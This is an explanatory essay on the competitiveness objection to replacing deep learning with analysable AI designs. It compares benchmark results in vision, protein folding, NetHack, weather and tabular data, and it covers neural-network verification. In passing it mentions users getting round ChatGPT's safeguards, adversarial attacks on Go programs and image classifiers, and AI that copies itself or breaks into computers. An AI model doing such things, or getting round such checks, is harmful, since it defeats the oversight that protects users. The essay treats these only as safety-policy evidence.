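# Could AI developers be made to give up deep learning for designs that can be assured safe? The competitiveness objection

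## What do critics of deep learning demand, and what is the competitiveness objection?

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are built with deep learning. A developer sets up a neural network, a circuit with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a computer adjusts them until the network performs well on a large amount of data. The resulting systems are powerful, but nobody can yet explain in detail how a large network produces its outputs. Some AI researchers think this should rule out deep learning for any system that could do serious harm. The best known of them is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a textbook used by more than 1,500 universities. Russell thinks developers should have to show that a powerful system is safe before releasing it, and he doubts that anyone can do this with deep learning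 in its present form.

The usual reply, known as the competitiveness objection, is that deep learning works so much better than the alternatives that a company or country giving it up would lose to one that kept it. This objection could be sound even if Russell were right about every danger, so it has to be judged on its own evidence.

### Trained networks and analysable systems

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, describes training as quintillions or more of small random adjustments that improve a circuit's performance on vast data sets. Its example is ChatGPT, then a network with 175 billion parameters. The network first learned to predict the next word across several hundred billion words of text. It then learned from thousands of sample conversations in which one paid participant played the user and another the machine. Finally,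 people ranked its candidate answers, and further training pushed the network toward the kind of answer they preferred. The designers chose the shape of the circuit, the data and the score to improve, but the adjustments, rather than any person, determined how the network worked out an answer.

A trained network is a neural network whose behaviour comes from adjusting its parameters on data, with no human-written account of how it works. Its developer can read all 175 billion parameters, but they do not correspond to anything a reader would recognise as a rule, a fact or a goal. The developer therefore cannot tell from the design whether, for example, the network will ever recommend a particular drug to a pregnant patient. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network functions after it has been trained, an effort that Russell compared to neuroscience. For most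 purposes, the developer still has to run the network to see what it does.

Running a system and observing its behavior can miss a lot. Russell's research group studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player, and found that an average player could beat them with an odd but legal style that would not trouble a human opponent. Similarly, an attacker can get a standard image classifier to label a picture as almost anything by making invisible changes to a few pixels.

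For most of AI's history, researchers broke intelligence into parts, worked out each part mathematically and combined the parts, much as aeronautical engineers do with aircraft. The result is an analysable system, whose designers understand what the parts mean and do and can work out the properties of the whole from the design.

A logic-based planner for a chemical plant is one example. Engineers list the relevant facts (valve 3 is open, tank 2 is full) and the available actions, each with its preconditions and effects. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. If the rule for opening valve 3 requires tank 2 to be empty, no plan will open valve 3 while the planner's records show tank 2 as full. An engineer can establish this before running the program by reading the rule and checking the search procedure.

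A probabilistic program does something comparable where the facts are uncertain. Its author writes code that describes how the data might have arisen, including how common a disease is, how often it causes a fever and how often the thermometer misreads. General-purpose inference code then works backwards from an observed fever to calculate the probability of each disease. Every number has a real-world meaning that a doctor can dispute. Russell regards probabilistic programming as the best tool for the purpose. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview about the fellowship that supports this work, he calls the systems he wants "well-founded", meaning that people can understand rigorously how they work, what they know, what they want and what they will do.

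An analysis of the chemical planner is only as good as its list of facts and rules. If the engineers forgot to include that valve 3 leaks, the plant will flood even though their proof is valid. In practice, a system can also combine the two sorts of design. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world Go champion in 2017, explores a tree of possible moves in the traditional way, but trained networks choose which branches to explore and evaluate the resulting positions. The Go programs that lost to an average player also combined search with trained networks, and their well-understood search procedure did not protect them from flaws in the networks.

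### Three versions of the demand

Russell stated what critics want most clearly in his Senate testimony. He pointed out that governments already regulate nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches, and said that they regulate sandwiches far more heavily than AI. In each case, the provider must show that the product meets stated safety criteria before anyone may deploy or sell it. He added, "If that's not possible, so be it." On this principle, a lack of evidence counts against a product, however useful it is.

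In the same testimony, Russell acknowledged that a regulator could have done little with the principle in 2023. Nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human survival, and nobody had a design template with reasonably guaranteed safety properties, like those for standard nuclear reactors. Extending the nuclear comparison, he wrote that existing methods of making a network safer through further training "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". He therefore asked for narrower rules at once, such as removing from the market any system that copies itself or breaks into other computers. Governments could mandate provably safe AI later, once it had been developed.

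People on both sides of this argument often run three demands together.

The demand for *abandonment* is that developers stop building on trained networks and move to analysable designs. Russell comes closest to this in the Schmidt Sciences interview, where he hopes to redirect effort away from "gargantuan and completely mysterious systems". In the testimony he saw no obvious way to fix the core problems of large language models, the networks behind chatbots, without dropping the idea that they are a good route to general-purpose AI in their present form. He was not rejecting them altogether, since he also thought such models were probably one piece of the puzzle. Air Mail's *The View from Here*, a profile of Russell, reports that he has argued since the 1990s that a relatively straightforward change of approach would keep the benefits of AI and reduce the risk. People who raise the competitiveness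 objection mainly doubt that the change is straightforward.

*Assurance for every design.* This demand is the "so be it" principle itself. It requires every design to have assurance, which means evidence and argument strong enough to justify confidence that a system meets a stated safety requirement. The principle does not mention neural networks, so a trained network that met the criteria could go on sale. Developers would have to abandon deep learning only if no network could ever meet the criteria. That is a technical forecast, and a regulator could adopt the rule without agreeing with it.

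*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that Russell co-wrote, puts the burden of proving safety on developers only "above some risk or capability thresholds", so small or weak systems would be exempt. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, supports a version of this. He wants governments to be able to block models that auditors judge too dangerous, and according to SiliconANGLE (2026) he based the idea on how cars, aircraft and drugs are regulated. Coin Insider reports that the audits would apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

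The parties disagree mainly about what counts as a demonstration of safety, not whether one should come first, since Amodei, who heads a company that sells trained networks, can accept the threshold version. He would accept technical testing and auditing. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence. ChatGPT's makers, for example, evaluated it for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of release. They also note that if a car drives a million miles without a driver stepping in, that is decent evidence about the next million miles, but only while conditions stay the same, and other motorists may start driving more aggressively around it. Developers can keep using deep learning if testing is enough to meet the standard, but they may have to give it up if only proof is enough. Russell has elsewhere put the tolerable risk as low as one in 100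 million.

Critics have also asked for a pause in training, which would not require developers to change their designs. Jin (2025), in *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*, recalls that Russell signed the 2023 open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

### The objection as an argument

Set out in steps, the competitiveness objection looks like this:

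1. On the tasks people most want done, trained networks far outperform analysable systems.
2. A company or country that gives up trained networks therefore falls behind those that keep them.
3. Knowing this, nobody will give them up alone.
4. A rule binding everyone cannot pass, or cannot be enforced if it does.
5. So the demand either changes nothing or, where people obey it, amounts to a halt.

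As it stands, the competitiveness objection applies only to the demand that developers abandon deep learning. It applies to the two demands for assurance only if no trained network can meet the standard. If some networks can, their developers will comply and keep using deep learning. Surprisingly, Russell comes closest to supplying the missing premise.

Both sides partly agree that trained networks are far more capable (premise 1). In 2023 Russell credited them with roughly human-level performance in speech recognition, machine translation and recognising objects in images. The size of the gap on each kind of task is an empirical question, and so is how much performance a network loses when its designers make it easier to analyse. The gap will last if it comes from the nature of the tasks, but a gap caused by decades of lopsided investment might close if the investment moved.

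According to premise 2, a developer whose systems are less capable will lose to its competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues, for the extreme case, that building human-level AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, and that fear of the winner gaining a decisive advantage may drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. But a developer might not have to choose between assurance and competitiveness. It could use trained networks as tools for building a system that it can then assure, and Dalrymple and colleagues believe that systems with guarantees could stay competitive with systems that have none. Or it could use assured designs only where a failure would kill people, and use networks for everything else.

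Some testimony from inside the industry supports the claim that nobody will move alone (premise 3). Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, reports Russell's account of a conversation with the head of one of the biggest AI companies, who is frightened of what a runaway machine might do but cannot slow down because rivals would overtake the company. One anonymous remark, passed on by a campaigner for regulation, is thin evidence. Russell's Senate testimony is stronger evidence because he was conceding a point against his own side. He thought developers were unlikely to drop large language models in the near future, given the billions of dollars going into them each month. He cited the investor Ian Hogarth's count of eight organisations that raised $20 billion in the first quarter of 2023, about ten times the US National Science Foundation's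 budget for the same period.

The best-known critic of deep learning thus granted much of premise 3 in the same document that makes the demand, though he pointed to money, while the objectors point to performance. The two are connected, but money depends on what buyers, insurers and governments will pay for. If any of them began to pay for assurance, developers' incentives would change. However, developers also have a motive besides rivalry. Russell put the value of general-purpose AI at about 14 quadrillion dollars, which even a firm with no competitors would find hard to give up.

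The objection depends mostly on premise 4, that no binding rule can pass or hold. In January 2026, Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* called stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable. He argued that the recipe for powerful systems is too simple, and that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going because nothing would make them stop. By September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was calling on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. But in November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still described stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". His view of how much slowing is possible nevertheless changed considerably between January and September, which is a reason for caution about claiming that a policy will never be politically possible.

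His two adjectives, "undesirable" and "infeasible", are separate claims, and only "infeasible" belongs to the fourth premise. "Undesirable" is a judgement about the benefits of AI and about who would build it first, and someone could hold it even if a treaty were easy to get. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, rejects both claims and wants a pause on AI research as soon as possible, followed by hard negotiation for an international slowdown. But if China proved determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing. This fallback applies premise 3 to states instead of companies.

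In 2023, Russell was more hopeful about agreement. He argued that every state has an interest in keeping AI under human control, and that governments had already reached agreements on ozone-destroying chemicals and nuclear safety. He also thought that policing the spread of software was essentially impossible, and looked instead to the very few factories that make advanced chips. Whether the premise holds depends on what regulators already require of trained networks in aircraft, cars and medical devices, on whether a law can force developers to change a design, and on what happens when one country goes first or others cheat.

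The two charges in the conclusion, step 5, differ in seriousness. A rule that everyone ignores does little harm, but a halt would forfeit all the benefits that AI would have brought. A ban on unproven systems amounts to a halt only if proven ones cannot follow, and Russell expected safety rules to push developers into the research that would make AI systems more predictable and controllable.

### The alignment tax and two kinds of competitiveness

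Safety researchers who expect deep learning to stay discuss this problem in terms of an "alignment tax". Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment (getting AI systems to try to do what people want) and credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". It includes lost performance, extra money and extra time. Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes, one with no tax, where the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one and nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one, and one with the maximum tax, where making the system safe destroys all its usefulness. In these terms, the competitiveness objection is that the tax on leaving deep learning is so close to the maximum that no developer will accept it.

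EA Forum's *alignment tax* summarises two ways Christiano saw of dealing with such a tax. One is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing algorithms that are already easier to align or by making existing ones easier to align. Campaigning for binding rules is an example of the first approach, and trying to make probabilistic programs as capable as networks is an example of the second. If that research succeeded, the politics would be much easier.

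The term doesn't quite fit a change of method. According to a reader's summary beneath *AI Alignment Landscape*, Christiano's post about the talk, he was thinking mostly about systems that learn, not about planning or deduction. His tax is the burden of adding safety to roughly the same machinery, whereas a developer who leaves deep learning also has to rebuild the capability. Evidence that a safety technique only slightly reduces a network's performance therefore doesn't show how much a developer would lose by doing without networks.

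In 2020, Evan Hubinger was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. His paper that year, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, split competitiveness into two parts. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead could build a system the safer way without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps the distinction but renames the first part "implementation competitiveness". It also links both parts to Christiano's term "alignment tax", calling a proposal competitive if it does not impose too much of this tax.

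A lack of performance competitiveness and a lack of training competitiveness have different remedies. A medical adviser built entirely from understood parts might match the best network but take specialists fifteen years to write. It would lack only training competitiveness, and better tools, a subsidy or a head start might make up for this. If three engineers could finish a planner in a month but it could not make sense of a doctor's letter, making it cheaper to build would not help. Premise 1 of the objection is about a lack of performance competitiveness, whereas much of the talk about races is about a lack of training competitiveness.

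Hubinger also wrote that a proposal to do nothing is quite safe in itself but "equally unacceptable", because it does not change what would have happened by default. The same reasoning applies to a laboratory that abandons deep learning while its rivals continue to use it. It does not answer Russell's whole position, because Hubinger compared only ways of building advanced AI by machine learning. He expressly set aside other approaches, including starting again from foundations that make safety easier and coordinating worldwide on not building advanced AI.

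## How far behind trained networks are systems built from understood parts?

The competitiveness objection starts from the claim that trained networks far outperform analysable systems on the tasks people most want done. Testing this means measuring the capability gap, the difference in performance between the best trained network and the best analysable system on the same task. Hardly anyone has set out to measure exactly that, and most of the evidence comes from contests and benchmarks run for other reasons. Their organisers usually gave every entry the same test, and sometimes the same training data, but rarely controlled for computing power or human labour. Analysable systems win on some tasks and aren't entered at all on others.

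### Images, proteins and language

The ImageNet contest is the classic example of a large gap. From 2010 its organisers gave every team the same 1.2 million or so photographs, labelled with 1,000 categories, and scored every program on the same hidden test photographs. A program had five guesses per picture and made an error if all five were wrong. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rates. The 2010 winner, which used hand-designed features, got 28.2% of the pictures wrong. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep network, got 16.4% wrong, while the runner-up got about 26% wrong. Later networks cut the error rate to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the task. A trained person gets about 5% wrong.

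The runner-up in 2012 used the older approach. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the team used Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small local patterns in a picture, and fed them to a linear classifier, which adds up weighted evidence for each category. Engineers understood the mathematics of each step, but the weights came from the training photographs, so even this program was only partly analysable. Nobody has managed to define a picture of a dog in terms of pixels, and a program with no training would presumably have done much worse. The contest therefore probably understates the gap. On the other hand, the organisers did not limit computing power, and AlexNet's makers trained it for most of a week on two graphics cards.

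Protein structure prediction went the same way. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which biologists try to predict from the sequence. Every two years the CASP contest tests these predictions on proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and about 90 is as good as a laboratory measurement. The older methods assembled shapes from fragments of known proteins and searched for the arrangement with the lowest energy, using formulas for the forces between atoms. In 2016 the best team had a median score of around 40 on the hardest class of proteins. In 2020 the AI company DeepMind entered a trained network, AlphaFold 2, which had a median of 87 on that class and 92.4 overall. CASP standardized the test but not the computing power or the size of the teams. Other leading entrants in 2020 also used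 networks, so the contest only allows a comparison of physics with networks across different years.

Nobody has an analysable system that can attempt open-ended work with language and software, so the gap there can't be measured. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 long professional assignments from 55 lines of business, all with verifiable outcomes. The best entry, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of them, and the top seven entries are all language models equipped with tools. In mathematics, the best models get close to full marks on the tests. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and has already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

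GPT-6 Astra also scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. An engineer who knew the rules of one such game could write a planner to solve it, but the benchmark tests whether the player can discover them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that the model reached 99.9% with a supporting program that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard program, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. So some of the performance people credit to a network depends on the ordinary software around it.

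### NetHack, where hand-written programs won

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 in which the player must descend through about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and climb out again. A single death ends the game. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted a NetHack contest between hand-written programs and trained networks. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked. All entries played the same version of the game, with a rotating set of characters, on the same type of rented machine. In the final round each submission played 4,096 games. No program came close to winning, so the median score decided the ranking.

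Hand-written bots took the top three places. The best of them, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry with a neural network. Even that entry was a hybrid that used a network for fighting and ordinary code for everything else. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports that the bots scored more than four times as high as neural approaches.

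AutoAscend shows what an analysable system looks like on a messy task. It records the levels, monsters and items it has seen, and it chooses among strategies that can interrupt one another, so it will stop exploring to fight and stop fighting for emergency healing. In a fight, it scores each of 34 possible actions and takes the one with the highest score. It follows three rules to avoid starving: it eats fresh corpses until full, eats stored rations when hungry, and prays when fainting, but no more than once every 500 turns. A reader who disagrees with any of these rules can change it.

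The organisers had all entries play the same game on the same machine, but did not equalise the labour or computing power used to build them. AutoAscend's makers wrote their program from scratch, and Hambro and colleagues note that such bots often ran to many thousands of lines. The best purely neural team trained each of its networks for ten billion steps on 224 processor cores and 16 graphics cards. According to Hambro and colleagues, the bots won mainly because their programmers could write in what they knew about the game, including long-term strategies that the networks had trouble learning from the score. The entries were also weak players. A score of 5,300 is just above what the NetHack community calls a beginner's, while the average winning human game scores about 7 million. Some entries even raised their median score by staying on the first few levels.

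Piterbarg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by recording which strategy AutoAscend was following at each moment and training networks to imitate it. Their best networks beat earlier fully neural agents by 127% when they learned only from recordings and by 25% when they could also practise. Making the networks larger was not enough to catch up with the bots.

Language models have done better since, because they already know a great deal about NetHack from text. Researchers usually score them by estimating how likely a human player who had reached the same dungeon depth and experience level would be to win. When *BALROG* (2024) introduced this test, the best model averaged 1.57%. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, report that the best published game by 2026 had scored 20.6%, with GPT-6 Astra. They then got 25.7% from GPT-5.6 by giving it a searchable log of everything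 that had happened. When the model had five attempts from the same starting seed and kept its log between them, its best run scored 40.8%. The later scores are from best games, while 1.57% was an average, so the improvement is large but smaller than it looks.

None of these studies ran the 2021 bots alongside language models. The closest comparison is *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), which had six models play 40 rounds of ten games and revise their own notes and tools between rounds. The mean score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000. AutoAscend's median score of 5,300 is similar, but it covers all characters, whereas Opus 5.5 always played a Valkyrie, one of the easiest. One in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries scored more than 30,000, so the bot was probably still ahead, at least under the study's two-hour limit per game. The other five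 models did far worse than Opus 5.5, and two of them got worse with practice.

The result for Rogue, an older game of the same type, is more lopsided but is weaker evidence. An experimental online *Leaderboard* lists 923 pieces of gold for a hand-written bot called Rog-O-Matic and 23 for the best language model. However, the leaderboard's author has tested only small models, for ten minutes each, on a single dungeon.

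### Weather forecasting

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both kinds of system every day. Its Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) divides the atmosphere into cells and steps the equations for air movement, heat and moisture forward in time. Scientists tune some of its formulas, such as those for clouds, to fit observations, but its main variables stand for physical quantities such as wind and temperature. This makes it one of the largest analysable systems in use. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) is a trained network that predicts the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its present state, then repeats the process. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) reports that ECMWF put AIFS into operation in February 2025 and in July added a version that produces a spread of 51 possible forecasts. AIFS uses about a thousandth of the energy that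 a conventional system needs to make a forecast.

ECMWF's network, AIFS, is now more accurate than its physics-based model, IFS, on many measures. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) compares forecasts with the centre's own best estimate of the actual weather. AIFS was 12 to 24 hours ahead in the medium range, so its six-day forecast was roughly as good as the five-day IFS forecast. Physics-based forecasting has historically taken about a decade to gain a day. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports a similar gain for ocean waves, with errors about 10% lower than those of the centre's operational wave model.

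Physics-based forecasts are still better in some regions. For wind speed near the ground, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) cites scorecards on which the learned ensemble was significantly better than the physics-based system in the tropics and north of them, but worse south of them. The study's own data covered only a short period and not every season. ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026, so the regional pattern may already have changed.

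The analysable, physics-based IFS is a day behind AIFS in accuracy, but ECMWF can't currently drop it because AIFS depends on it. ECMWF trained AIFS on past states of the atmosphere that scientists had reconstructed by combining observations with the physics-based model, and AIFS starts each forecast from an analysis made with the IFS.

### Data in tables

Banks, courts and hospitals keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each person and a column for each fact, such as age or number of missed payments. In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that organisations making high-stakes decisions should stop using models whose workings nobody can follow, known as black boxes, and use interpretable ones instead. She thought the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability was largely a myth for data whose columns already mean something. One of her examples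 was COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS may use more than 130 facts, but her group found a model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences that was about as accurate.

Rudin also had a general reason to expect such results. On many datasets, a large number of quite different models fit about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. She rejected the usual compromise of keeping a black box and using a second program to explain its outputs. The explanation must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that was always right would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) likewise warns that popular explanation methods may misdescribe what a model does.

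The strongest interpretable method for data in tables is usually the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. It learns from data, as a neural network does, but fits a separate curve for each column, and sometimes a surface for a pair of columns, and adds up their values to make a prediction. A doctor can look at the curve for age and see how much being 70 adds to a patient's predicted risk.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an EBM with nine other models on the same health survey data. The EBM scored 0.8430, where 1 is perfect. An ordinary neural network scored 0.8432, and TabICL, a large network pretrained to make predictions from tables, scored 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference below 0.005 would not matter, and by that standard the EBM was no worse than any of the nine. The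 EBM took a tenth of a second to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. The paper's wider conclusion is that leakage (inputs that give away the answer) explains the accuracy figures in this field better than the choice of model does.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) made a broader comparison, across 40 datasets. The EBM again had the highest average score, 0.9188, against 0.9174 and 0.9168 for two versions of boosted trees. Its lead was wider on the 16 artificial datasets, which is a reason not to give its first place much weight. The comparison included no neural networks, but boosted trees are also black boxes, because they add up hundreds of small decision trees, too many for anyone to follow. For years they were the leading models for tabular data.

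In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux confirmed that tree-based models outperformed networks on 45 datasets of around 10,000 rows, after giving every method the same number of attempts to find good settings. Useless columns hurt the networks' performance, and the networks tended to smooth over abrupt jumps in the data. But the tree-based models were black boxes too, so the result removes a reason for using networks on tables without showing that a simple model would do as well.

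It is also getting old. In January 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues published a new version of TabPFN, a network trained on around 100 million artificial tables. It takes in a whole new table at once and makes predictions without further training. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in a few seconds than tree-based methods tuned for four hours. Rudin's claim therefore has to hold against pretrained networks that did not exist when she made it. The heart study included two such networks. The EBM beat TabPFN by 0.0042, although the researchers attributed this to TabPFN having seen only a sample of the training data.

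### Which side do hybrids count for?

AlphaGo combined search with trained networks, so either side could claim it. Without the networks, it would have resembled the Go programs of the early 2010s, which played like good amateurs. It would also have been much weaker without search. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, gives a rating of 5,185 for the whole system and 3,055 for the network playing alone. A 200-point lead on that scale means winning about three games in four, so the whole system would beat the network alone essentially every time.

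AlphaGo is evidence that trained networks are more capable, since nobody could have built it without them. Chess programs also moved to trained networks, but more gradually. Stockfish, the leading chess program, evaluated positions with hand-written formulas for years. Its developers added a small trained network in 2020 and later removed the formulas.

For assurance, a hybrid of ordinary code and trained networks can count as analysable for any property that would hold whatever the networks produced, but it should count as a trained network for every other property. For example, if someone replaced AlphaGo's networks with a random number generator, the program would play terribly but would still make only legal moves, because ordinary code generates the list of moves. Its designers can therefore assure that it follows the rules of Go, but not that it plays well. Similar programs turned out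 to have weaknesses that an average player could exploit.

By this test, most successful hybrids are trained networks with good tools. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, wrote 78 NetHack skills in ordinary code, such as exploring a level or escaping danger, and let 14 language models choose among them instead of choosing each keystroke. Average progress rose from 0.69% to 1.98%, and the cost of a game fell from $4.35 to $0.59. A programmer can read each skill, but the network still chooses when to use it, and that choice often determines whether the character lives.

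Results differ when the network does its work before the system runs. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave AI coding agents a description of a game, a raw interface and an empty file, and had them write a program that would play without further help from a model. They tested the programs on maps and starting positions that the agents had not seen. On an unpublished dungeon game, programs by GPT-6 Astra succeeded 97.9% of the time, and each took the model about an hour or less to write. Its programs for the strategy game StarCraft II won 16, 12 and 5 out of 16 games against the hardest built-in opponent, which is allowed to cheat. An earlier model's programs had won none.

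A program of this kind has no trained part, so it counts as analysable if people can understand its code. Whether they can, and whether models can also supply a proof that it works, are separate questions. Because a trained network wrote the program, it doesn't help someone who wants developers to abandon such networks altogether. It is much more useful to someone who only wants assurance, since it replaces the human labour that made hand-written systems expensive. The results do not yet show how such programs compare with networks that play the game themselves. Beating StarCraft's built-in opponents is far below the standard of AlphaStar, a DeepMind network that reached the top league of human players in 2019.

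Language models seem to adopt this division of labour without much prompting. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 37.5% in its first chess games against a weakened Stockfish. It wrote its own chess engine, corrected it after particular mistakes, and averaged 73.3% by the end.

### What predicts a small gap

Analysable systems do well where people have already turned the situation into meaningful facts. A programmer can write a rule about a column headed "age", the air pressure at a point on a grid or NetHack's symbol for a jackal. But a photograph is a long list of brightness values, none of which means anything by itself. The hardest part of image classification is getting from those values to facts about the scene, and nobody knows how to write that part by hand. Much the same is true of getting from the words of a doctor's letter to facts about the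 patient.

Knowing the laws that connect the facts also helps, but only when computing with them is feasible. Meteorologists can do this, which is why the IFS is only about a day behind. Protein scientists understand the forces between atoms reasonably well, but simulating a whole protein as it folds takes an enormous amount of computation. By 2020, laboratories had published about 170,000 protein structures, from which a network could learn to predict new ones without simulating the folding.

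On tabular data, more powerful models may have little room to improve. An EBM, boosted trees and three kinds of neural network all scored within about half a percentage point of one another, probably because the survey answers contain only so much information about who has heart disease. If so, the tie should last even as networks improve. The bots' lead in NetHack looks less secure. It came from written knowledge that the networks of 2021 had no good way to use, and language models have been trained on the same guides that the bots' authors read.

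Analysable systems are narrow in every field. AutoAscend only plays NetHack, and the IFS only forecasts weather. Developers have to build each system separately, so it is not feasible to build a product this way if it must do thousands of different things, even if each one is easy. Coding agents may reduce that work, but a chatbot's maker does not know in advance which programs its users will need.

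The gap varies so much, even within one kind of task, that an average over tasks is of very little use. *XNNTab* (2025) tested several models on seven data tables, which it identifies by two-letter codes. The figures below compare an ordinary neural network with the better of two simple methods, logistic regression and a single decision tree. The score gives equal weight to each category the model has to tell apart, and 1 is perfect.

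| Table | Neural network | Better simple model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.796 | 0.787 | 0.009 |
| CH | 0.751 | 0.735 | 0.016 |
| CR | 0.693 | 0.701 | −0.008 |
| SB | 0.945 | 0.921 | 0.024 |
| CO | 0.870 | 0.844 | 0.026 |
| CA | 0.955 | 0.932 | 0.023 |
| GE | 0.632 | 0.448 | 0.184 |

The average gap is 0.039, but the gap on each of the seven tables is far from that figure. A simple model does almost as well or slightly better on six of them, and does too badly on GE to be a serious option. Someone could therefore make it look as if interpretability doesn't reduce performance by leaving out GE, or as if it does by adding more tables like GE.

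The choice matters even more across different kinds of task. The first premise of the competitiveness objection is clearly true if one weights tasks by what the leading AI companies sell, because language and software then dominate. It is probably false in most cases if one counts only decisions about bail, credit or medical screening that organisations make from tabular data. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but a regulator could not use either to predict what would happen if it required an analysable design for one particular use.

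A regulator can't always work this out from a description of the data, either. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression (a search for a formula that fits the data) were consistently the best at predicting numbers, and features of the dataset, such as how nearly linear it was, were a good guide to which method would win. For sorting cases into two categories, there was no stable ranking, and the same features didn't help. Bail and credit decisions are mostly of this second type, so a court or bank that wants to know what it would lose by giving up its network has to test both the network and interpretable methods on its own records.

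## How much performance is lost when a network is made easier to analyse?

No analysable system comes close to deep learning on photographs and language, but a developer can train a deep network under a constraint that lets people prove or understand something about it. The resulting loss is an alignment tax in Christiano's original sense. Some constraints let people prove that small changes to an input won't alter the network's answer, and others make its internal workings readable. They require anything from a few per cent more parameters to a thousand times more computing, and the least demanding constraint leaves most of the network as opaque as before.

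### Proofs about small changes to an input

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no slight change to a particular picture can alter a classifier's answer. It replaces each brightness value in the picture with a range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, then calculates the range of values each neuron could produce, layer by layer, up to the final scores. For example, if a neuron doubles its first input and subtracts its second, and both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, its output must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If the lowest possible score for "dog" is above the highest possible score for every other category, the classifier must answer "dog" for every picture within the original ranges, which include far more pictures than anyone could test.

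The calculated ranges are often too wide, because the verifier partly ignores how the neurons depend on one another. If the ranges for the final scores overlap, the verifier has proved nothing. It can then split the region into smaller pieces and try each one, or search for an altered picture that does fool the network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that settling every case is NP-complete for common types of network, so no known method is fast on all of them.

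Developers therefore train networks to be easy to verify, and this costs accuracy. A standard test is CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for networks trained with recent methods. Suppose one of these networks sees 100 new photographs, and an attacker may move every colour value up or down by 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. Going by the measured rates:

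- The network labels about 84 photographs correctly and 16 wrongly.
- For 66 of the 84, the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer.
- For about 11, some permitted change does alter it.
- For about 7, the verifier has not decided after 1,000 seconds on each.

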